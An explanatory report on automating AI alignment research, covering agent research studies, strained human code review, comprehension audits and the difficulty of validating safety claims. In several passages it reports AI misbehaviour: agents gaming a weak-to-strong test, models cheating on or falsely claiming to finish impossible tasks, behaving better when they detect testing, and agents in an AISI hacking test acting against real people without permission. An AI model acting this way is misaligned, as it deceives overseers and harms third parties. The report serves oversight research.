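
*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) gives a similar list. Africa, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the speed of automation depends on five factors: how easily people can verify the output, how well they have specified the task, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that type of work, and how many fields a person has to combine. The list leaves out the harm a failure would cause, which matters more for deciding what people can safely delegate than for judging what an AI can do.

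Agents' results change a lot when the task has no fixed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well on the ten faults. They had six days, $3,000 of model usage for each question, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

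The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the collaborators the team had surveyed beforehand. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas close to the original authors' ideas, but they gave up their most ambitious ones within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers raised many of the objections human graders later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research, and they finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

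The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. One grader, Africa, had argued months earlier that agents would struggle with this kind of task. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model doesn't seem to explain them, but stronger models have come out since. At least for mid-2026, the contrast with the ten-failures study is hard to explain without the score.

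### Sorting other safety tasks

The same conditions give a rough idea of which other safety tasks agents can speed up.

| Task | Cheap experiments | Fixed score | Quick feedback | Small harm from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Yes | Yes, for known faults | Yes | Yes, in a closed test environment |
| Interpretability experiments | Usually | For some steps | Usually | Usually |
| Theory | Yes | For proofs | For proofs | Depends on who relies on it |
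| Building evaluations | Usually | No | No | No |
| Choosing research directions | No | No | No | No |

Red teaming means attacking a model to find out how it misbehaves. Agents are well suited to it when the team knows what it is looking for, because a successful attack on a known weakness is easy to recognise. Looking for a fault that nobody has described is harder. Chen and colleagues point out that without a benchmark, their agents would have nothing to improve against.

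In interpretability work, Africa counts training a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, as routine execution if someone has already chosen the settings. Working out what a feature represents is open-ended, because several explanations may fit the same data.

In theoretical work, a computer can in principle check a proof once someone has stated the theorem precisely, but there is no comparable way to check whether the theorem is about the right thing. For example, a definition of deceptive behaviour may support elegant proofs and still leave out the kind of deception that people worry about.

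Building evaluations is hard for people and for the agents METR tested. Even the researchers who built the weak-to-strong test missed the ways agents would exploit it. A mistake also does more harm here, because every agent that optimises against a bad evaluation works towards the wrong goal. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Agents may take over part of this work too. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test, although people would still have to decide whether to trust it.

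Choosing research directions has none of the features that help AI agents speed up a safety task. It can take years to learn whether a research programme was worth starting, and by then it has used staff and computing power that could have gone to other work.

### Is judgement a lasting exception?

Africa argues that the main limit on alignment research is already in the lower rows of that table. The hard part is formalisation (turning a vague worry into a precise question), followed by deciding which questions matter. Three of the five research agendas Africa considered still lacked the right precise questions. An AI can propose 20 ways to define a problem, but somebody has to recognise the one that captures the worry. Africa expected AI to help with this by a factor of about two, and did not expect a large jump in the 18 months to September 2027.

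Africa admitted that the quantitative evidence on formalisation was thin, and much of the case rests on researchers' views. In Anthropic's next-step test, the model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice in 64% of cases where the researcher had gone wrong and about 20% of cases where the researcher had chosen well.

Neither percentage measures who has better judgement overall, because Anthropic chose the moments by how well the person had done. Suppose every decision belonged to one of these two groups. The model would have the better suggestion more than half the time only if researchers went wrong in over 68% of their decisions, which seems unlikely. The judge model also had information on how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried the alternative. This hindsight probably raised the first figure and lowered the second.

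The change between models is more informative, since they faced the same moments. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time on the first set, and Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. A model like this could already be useful as a second opinion, but a researcher who always followed it would override many of their own good decisions, and people often don't know at the time that they have made a poor choice.

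Two newer studies looked at judgement earlier in a project. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models to propose small experiments based on seven recent papers, predict the results and rank their own proposals. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and a panel of AI judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked proposals matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that they did better than taking the experiment each model had written down first. Human experts might have judged the experiments differently from the AI panel.

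*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on research published up to the end of 2025, with papers that people in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches. This partly supports Africa, since agents were better at naming a worthwhile topic than at turning it into a workable plan. However, the comparison measures resemblance to human papers, so a good proposal that no human pursued would count as a miss.

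A plausible reason that judgement lags behind coding is that it is harder to check. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and maths, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. Better ways of checking such choices could therefore speed up progress, and Africa lists this among the developments that could overturn the forecast.

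Anthropic thinks research taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. It also argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which requires few brilliant choices. The two agent studies support this on problems where results can be scored. They are weaker evidence for problems that nobody has yet defined precisely, which make up much of alignment research.

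Judgement could remain a human job without slowing down all the research. If choosing directions takes a tenth of a researcher's time and agents do the rest, that researcher could in principle direct ten times as many projects. The gain will be smaller if the researcher also has to check the results of every project.

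## Human review of AI-written work and the evidence from software engineering

Programmers have checked one another's work for decades, a practice called code review. On most teams, a programmer who wants to change the shared code submits the change as a pull request. A colleague reads it, comments on particular lines and asks for corrections, and the team then merges or rejects it. AI agents now write many of these changes, so software teams have more experience than most with what happens when people have to check far more work than before.

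### What code review does

Code reviewers look for defects, but review also spreads understanding, because at least two people then know how the change works. It also assigns responsibility, because a named person has approved the change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main challenge, and another study in which participation in review predicted how many defects turned up after release.

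A human author has usually spent hours on a code change and can explain it to the reviewer. When an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the first person to work out what it does. Each change then takes more effort to understand, and there are more changes to review.

When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude. Respondents preferred to delegate tasks whose results they could easily check. Some spent more time on tasks with Claude than without it, because they had to understand and clean up code they hadn't written. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Models have improved a lot since then, but reviewers still need time to read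 even good code.

Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as code output per engineer rose eightfold. An engineer who spent five hours a week on review in 2024 would need 40 hours a week to review eight times as much code as carefully. Few people have that much time, so code waits longer for review or reviewers read it less closely.

### More code and fewer comments per line

Reviewers in public AI projects seem to be reading less closely. Bodkin and colleagues collected pull requests from 2,135 GitHub repositories (the folders that hold a project's code) belonging to 224 organisations. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted only reviews, comments and merges within eight weeks of submission, to treat all periods alike.

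AI-assisted changes were identified by the traces that coding tools leave, such as a line in the change's description. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had such a trace. The true share of AI-assisted pull requests is higher, because many tools leave no trace.

Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to 17,700, an increase of 183%. Contributors with no trace of AI use also submitted 132% more, which suggests that many of them used AI without leaving a trace.

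The table compares review in early 2024 with review in June 2026. It leaves out accounts that submit changes in bulk. The last two rows come from dividing the study's monthly totals by the number of reviewed changes.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
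| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the 2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on the others. The rate fell mostly because changes got longer. Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each change, but an AI-assisted change was about twice as long as a change in 2024.

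People reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes throughout. The share for AI-assisted changes was about 8 percentage points lower in a typical month. That gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of core contributors instead of their number of pull requests, so a few projects with many pull requests probably account for it.

Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, usually with automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%. Much of this decline in review came from projects new to the data. Projects active throughout still reviewed 44% of such changes in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues did not classify the content of the changes, so some may have been routine updates that never needed much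 review.

Reviewers may understand as much as before even though they leave fewer comments. The line counts include generated files and copied libraries, which hardly anyone reads line by line. Automated reviewers may catch slips that people used to point out. Code may also need fewer corrections. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Reviewers can also ask an agent to explain a change, which leaves no comment on GitHub.

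The timing is another reason for caution. By October 2025, comments on changes with no trace of AI had already fallen to 72% of their 2024 rate, although only about 3% of pull requests that quarter had a trace. Either a lot of AI use went undetected or something else was also reducing comments. Bodkin and colleagues treat the fall as a reason to look more closely. They did not measure whether defects increased.

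Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." This fits the pattern on GitHub, though one researcher's habits don't show what a whole company does.

The queueing model predicts an ever-growing backlog only if reviewers keep working at the same pace. The GitHub figures suggest reviewers avoided at least some of the backlog by reading each line less closely. A manager who tracked only waiting times and approval rates could miss this.

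### Whether teams deliver faster

In two experiments, METR randomly assigned developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. In early 2025, it found that AI slowed developers down, but the tools have changed so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 open-source developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. A reanalysis of the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

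These figures probably understate the gain because developers held back some tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. More importantly for this section, developers recorded their own working time, so the results don't show how much time their colleagues spent on review.

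Surveys give much larger numbers. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains between February and April. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected such a gap, because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. Anthropic staff estimated in 2025 that 27% of their work with Claude would not otherwise have happened. Somebody may still have to review this extra work, even if it adds little value.

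The survey answers are probably too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of 10 times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value. METR's own staff, who know how unreliable such estimates have been, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

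Faster individual work helps users only if the team can release it. DORA, a Google research programme, studies how quickly and reliably software teams release their work. In 2024, it found that teams that used more AI tended to deliver more slowly. TechTarget (2025) reported that this link had disappeared by 2025, but that AI use was still associated with less stable releases. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarised the result as higher throughput, often with lower stability. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on a survey of nearly 5,000 people. Such a survey can show that AI use and instability go together, but not that one causes the other.

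DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) tells managers to expect a temporary drop in productivity when they adopt AI. Part of the drop comes from a "verification tax", the time developers spend reviewing generated code they don't fully trust. Testing and approval also have to expand to handle the extra code, or a backlog forms. The report is more a planning guide than a new measurement. Its example calculation gives a 39% return on investment, which DORA calls a "high-uncertainty estimate", according to InfoQ (2026).

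Newer data suggest that automated checks have adapted faster than people. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026 on CircleCI, a service that runs such checks for software teams. Builds were succeeding more often than at the start of the year, even though teams were running more checks on each one, but most teams weren't shipping faster. Activity on unfinished changes had risen by 40% since the first quarter, as one would expect if developers start more work than their colleagues can review and merge.

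Other companies report similar pressure on review. LinearB found that teams merge AI-assisted pull requests at less than half the rate of human-written ones. Dubach cites 2025 data from Faros AI in which developers merged 98% more pull requests while review time rose by 91% and bugs by 9%. CircleCI, LinearB and Faros AI all sell tools for managing software delivery, so they have a commercial interest in reporting delivery problems.

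InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26%. Engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. Checking may have used up some of the time saved, but people may also have got used to AI and forgotten how long tasks took without it.

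Overall, the evidence points to a large increase in code, a smaller gain in delivery and heavier demands on reviewers. Nobody has measured how much of the delay comes from review and how much from other obstacles, such as unclear requirements or slow releases.

### When the work is easy to check

Some projects largely avoid the review bottleneck. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic for one class of API errors (failed requests between programs), and the errors became a thousand times rarer. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Reading 800 fixes at half an hour each would take ten working weeks, but anyone could see from the error count that the fixes were working.

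In another case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. The result was also easy to check, because the jobs either crashed or kept running.

The fixed correctness checks in Anthropic's training-code test likewise let Claude try many versions without a person reading every one.

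Checks like these cover only what somebody thought to measure. A falling error count shows that the known problem is going away, but one of the 800 fixes could still have made something else worse. Agents may also learn to satisfy a check without doing the job, as some did in the weak-to-strong experiment. Somebody also has to build the checks. On a mature project that may have taken years, and an AI that finishes a large job in days may be relying on all of that work.

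### AI reviewers and better tests

The most obvious way to review more code is to have AI review it. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on Claude reads proposed changes before they can merge. When the company ran it over past changes, it found the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Expert engineers had let all of these bugs through, so catching a third is a real improvement.

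Catching a third of the bugs that would have caused incidents doesn't make up for the growth in code. If code output rises eightfold, with the same number of serious bugs per thousand lines and human review catching the same share of them, the AI reviewer would still leave more than five times as many incidents as before. To keep the number level, the reviewer would have to catch seven-eighths of the bugs, or the code would have to improve a lot. Anthropic's analysis also covers only bugs that caused known incidents, and it doesn't measure how much time engineers would spend on false alarms.

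An AI reviewer may also have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that the review is good enough. Companies could test this directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests checking how much human and automated review each known defect received. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the paper also proposes telling an AI to sabotage an experiment and checking whether the usual oversight catches the sabotage. Such tests would be more informative than the number of changes an AI reviewer has approved.

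Better automated tests are less controversial, and DORA recommends them as a way to recover from the productivity drop. They save the most human time on faults that a program can recognise. The CircleCI figures show their limits, since builds got healthier but most teams still didn't release faster. A test can show that a feature works as specified, but people still have to decide whether they want the feature and whether it fits the rest of the system.

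### Reviewing a sample

Reviewers who can't check everything closely can check a random sample. If a fraction p of all work has a serious problem, the chance of finding at least one case in n reviews is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 10%, 22 reviews give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance of finding none is 0.9²², or just under 0.1. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that the same 90% chance requires 45 reviews if the failure rate is 5%, and 9 if it is 25%. At a 10% failure rate, a 99% chance of finding at least one failure requires 44 reviews.

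These numbers hardly depend on the total amount of work. A company that doubles its output doesn't have to double its sample, so sampling avoids the queue that builds up when people review every item. The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they look at. If they recognise only 70% of failures, they need 32 reviews instead of 22.

The sample can show that something is wrong with the process, but it misses most of the individual faults. Suppose a company produces 1,000 pieces of work and 100 of them are faulty. A sample of 22 would catch about two of them on average, leaving about 98 until somebody investigated further. If only one of the 1,000 were faulty, the sample would have a 2.2% chance of including it. Reviewers can improve these odds by concentrating on risky work, such as large changes that nobody commented on, but they then need a separate random sample to estimate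 the overall failure rate.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose using sampling to check people's understanding instead of the code itself. In their comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of research work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and studies it before telling the people responsible. Those people then get short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, where they have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail.

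They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. At least one of them has to understand each important aspect of the work. They don't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network any better than the rest of the industry can. If they fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until they show they understand it. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses permission to release anything.

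In one invented example, a program tests several versions of a model and passes the best one to other teams. The developers explain the design well. When the auditor asks what happens if a test run stops early, the team leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could rank first. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails the audit, even though a colleague had reviewed every change and the automated tests had passed.

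A second invented team passes the audit despite making a mistake. Its engineer reran a test that had given a strange result and reported only the second run, without a good reason for leaving out the first. The engineer can explain what happened and admits the weakness when asked. The audit therefore measures whether people understand their work, and a company would still need other checks on whether the work is right.

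A pilot would need at least two full-time auditors for about three months. At roughly two audits a week, they could complete the 22 audits needed for a 90% chance of detecting a 10% failure rate. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting the time needed to introduce the auditors to the company and give them access. That comes to about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, which a large AI company could easily provide.

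The larger burden would fall on everyday work. Because an audit could concern almost anything, staff would have to understand all the work they approve. If agents produce more than people can follow, the company would have to slow down, hire more people or fail its audits. The audits would stop the company from getting around this bottleneck by approving work that nobody understands, but they would not remove it.

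People may not need to understand every detail. Chan and colleagues compare AI assistance to high-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software without dealing with the underlying machine instructions. Engineers who understand the design, the main risks and the tests might be able to oversee much more code than they could read. But programmers can ignore those instructions because the tools that produce them rarely make mistakes. AI agents are not yet that reliable, and in the first invented example the serious fault was in a detail.

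Nobody has piloted comprehension audits yet, so it isn't clear how well they would work. Staff might prepare convincing answers, or auditors might ask weak questions. If a pilot found few problems, that could mean either that staff understand their work well or that the audits are too easy. Bodkin and colleagues would at least have auditors grade separately at first and aim for 90% agreement. The AI companies would also need expert, independent auditors, who are scarce.

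### What applies to safety research

Much safety research consists of code and experiments, so its reviewers face the same growth in volume. Safety teams may respond as software teams seem to have done, by still requiring human approval but reviewing each piece of work less carefully. A company could then report that people had approved all its safety work, even though nobody had examined much of it closely.

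AI also gives safety teams new ways to keep up. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave detailed logs and that companies can monitor them constantly, which people would not accept. Automation also frees up researchers' time, some of which could go to oversight, but companies may use that time to build more capable models, or employ fewer researchers. The remaining researchers may also lose some of the skill that review requires. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who learned a new programming library with AI ended up worse at understanding and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average.

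Other lessons from software engineering apply less well to AI safety work. Many software faults eventually cause a crash or a complaint, and the team can often restore the previous version. A flaw in a training method can end up in the model, where it may be hard to detect and remove. A wrong conclusion about safety may have no visible effect until someone relies on it.

Code review also usually assumes that the author is trying to do good work. AI research agents sometimes cheat, and a capable model might hide a problem where reviewers are least likely to look. A small random sample can reveal widespread carelessness, but it would probably miss a single act of sabotage, so reviewers would have to examine the most critical work every time.

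The biggest difference between software engineering and AI safety work is in what can be tested. A programmer can often write down what a program should do and have a computer check it, which is why some large software jobs now go so quickly. No comparable test can show that a model will behave honestly in situations its developers have not thought of.

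## Validating claims that an AI system is safe

A team can check that a program sorts lists correctly by running it on a million lists. Using the same method to check that a model will never seriously harm anyone would mean giving the model real chances to do so, and if the claim were false, the test could cause the harm.

Researchers rely on indirect measures of safety. They put models through invented scenarios and count the lies. They train small models, called model organisms, to have a known fault and check whether their tools detect it. They also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge what each result implies about how the model will act when harm is possible.

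### Tests that a model may recognise

Unlike a sorting program, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Covert misbehaviour became more common when the experimenters suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and less common when they added reasoning about being in a test. Some of the good behaviour in ordinary tests may therefore come from models that have noticed they are being tested.

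*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tries to measure this problem by comparing test scenarios with real sessions in which staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used Claude for coding. If the task itself makes a model suspicious, the model would probably be just as suspicious of that task in real use, so the test is still a reasonable guide. The test is less informative if the model is suspicious because its surroundings seem artificial. AISI found no sabotage of research by three Anthropic models from 2025, but warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success.

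In July 2026, AISI unexpectedly saw how models behave when harm is possible. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that acted against real people and organisations without permission during a hacking test with open internet access. The agents took 19 such actions, including attempts to put malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

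Even this didn't show how the models behave when they know the harm is real, because AISI wasn't sure when the agents had understood that it was real, or to what extent they had believed they were in a fictional test.

A result for a model on its own may not hold for a product built around it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold (the instructions and tools around a model) raised one model to the top score on one measure but made no difference to another model.

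### Errors that survive review

Deciding what a test result implies is a fuzzy task, a term *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses for tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which competent experts may disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is a crisp task, because somebody can check whether it works. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People rarely get it wrong when asked whether a picture shows a bus, though nobody can define exactly what makes it show one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

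Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing the idea at little risk. A company that wrongly concludes its model is safe may release it before finding any evidence to the contrary, and the first such evidence may be a disaster.

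Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. This work produces an overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence into a judgement of how likely the next model is to be safe. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys that model, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that no model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal) and ask how the plan could still fail.

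A claim that an AI system is safe can be mistaken because individual results behind it are wrong. Researchers might, for instance, believe that a test measures honesty when it measures something else. The claim can also be mistaken when every result is right within its stated uncertainty, if people treat results that share an assumption as independent when combining them.

Human research has both problems, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it was being tested. Reviewers will also have more research to check, and some of it may eventually rest on arguments that people can't follow.

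There is some evidence that agents already present bad work as good. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Those cases were easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks were impossible. It is plausible that AI-written alignment research contains more hidden errors than human research, but nobody has measured this.

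Reviewers who know about the errors could also give each AI-written paper less weight. That would make overconfidence less likely, but thousands of new papers might then change informed opinion only as much as a few dozen careful human-written ones, and validation would still be the bottleneck.

### What a hundred studies are worth

A simple calculation shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose n equally good studies estimate the same quantity, such as how often a model lies, and we average their results. Each study's error has variance s², and the errors of any two studies have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

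(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If k studies were fully independent, the variance of their average would be s²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent studies that would be worth as much as the n correlated ones:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Number of studies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

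At a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, 100 studies are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and 1,000 are equivalent to about 5. This equivalent number, k, can't exceed 1/ρ, however many studies there are. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

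The 0.2 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation between the errors of safety studies. The nearest measurements come from AI judges that compare pairs of answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, counting every vote as independent made one system look significantly better, although a sounder test showed no significant difference.

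Using better judges from different companies made their errors more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that more accurate models share more of their errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families under the same prompt doesn't make errors independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), errors stayed correlated even between two different kinds of AI judge.

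Mixing strong and weak models made the panel's judgments more independent. The errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six frontier ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But a majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. More independent judges help only if they are also reasonably accurate.

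The most promising way to lower the correlation between safety studies' errors is to use methods that would fail for different reasons. Suppose the 100 studies use five methods, with 20 studies each, and errors have a correlation of 0.2 within a method and none between methods. The 100 studies are then worth about 21 independent ones instead of 4.8. The real gain would probably be smaller, because even very different behavioural tests may all assume that the model can't tell it is being tested. Using separate teams, datasets and models would also lower the correlation, as long as the studies don't all rely on the same idea of how models work.

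The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero, but they won't if all the studies rely on the same false assumption. Suppose each of ten papers has a 10% chance of being wrong. If these chances were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be one in ten billion. If half of each paper's risk comes from one assumption they all share, that chance is at least 5%. An eleventh paper built on the same assumption would not reduce that 5%, but a good test of the assumption might.

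### Judging the research or the researcher

People accept a lot of research they can't check themselves. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguishes judging research directly from judging the process that produced it. A reader can assess a string theory textbook's accuracy by trying to follow the physics, or by looking at the authors' reputations and the peer review.

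Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. The same story would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence. Similarly, a convincing report from an AI is weaker evidence if the AI could write an equally convincing report about a false result. Researchers then need to know more about the AI itself, for example from its behaviour on tasks they can check or from tools that show what it is trying to do.

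Carlsmith also sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a single number, as in the study of ten alignment failures. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people test ideas by experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue about a claim, at least until after they have to decide. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are mostly like this, and experts in both have a poor record of agreeing.

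Much alignment research is normal science, and in some ways it is easier than biology because experiments run at computer speed and researchers can inspect every part of a model. But an overall safety assessment is partly conceptual, even when every experiment in it is normal science, because someone has to work out which dangers to look for and how the experiments fit together.

Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful, partly because companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. They also want AI to do biology, design products and plan business strategy, where good work is hard to recognise too. AI also doesn't have to produce superhuman research at first, because an AI that safely matched the best human researchers would already make the work much faster. Its output should also be easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's.

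The other reason for hope is that AI could do a huge amount of empirical work on evaluation itself. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find the ones they missed. Automating experiments like these, which people can check, would help them automate research that is harder to check.

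This seems right, but people can only plant mistakes they have thought of. Carlsmith acknowledges other limits. A company can repeat a training run that fails because of a bad evaluation, but may not get a second chance after a bad safety assessment. Methods developed for biology may also arrive too late if companies automate AI research first.

### What empirical checks can establish

*Automation collapse*, an essay on plans for automated safety research, raises a problem with relying on experiments alone. Suppose an agent invents new alignment methods and trains models with them, and people run a fixed set of tests on those models. The tests may seem to show which methods work without anyone needing to understand them.

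But people would first need good reasons to think that the tests would catch an unsafe model. The agent, its research environment and the tests then amount to one large safety method that people designed and have to justify like any other. This is the "collapse" in the title. For example, if somebody argued that the tests are reliable as long as the agent doesn't optimise too hard against them, they would have to show how much optimisation is too much.

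People could avoid the collapse by judging the agent's own arguments for its methods. This requires reviewers who can follow the arguments and, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, some reason to think that people tend to accept only good ones.

According to the essay, automation could still be useful. If people could justify one set of tests, agents might use it to try thousands of methods. People wouldn't have to repeat the slow work of justifying tests until agents became good enough to defeat them. The essay also recommends looking for simpler plans with less automation, because they are easier to analyse and may work with weaker, safer models.

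### Using AI to help people check

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work that is too large or too hard to check directly. One approach breaks a hard question into easier ones. Another is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Debate relies on the idea that defending a lie is harder than exposing one.

Debate seems to help people judge claims more accurately, but it leaves them far from reliable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing from a single AI adviser assigned to one side did not help. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. About half the judges started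 with a false belief by design, so the large gain was from a low starting point. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

AI judges did less well. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that replaced human judges with AI ones to save time could therefore lose the benefit of debate.

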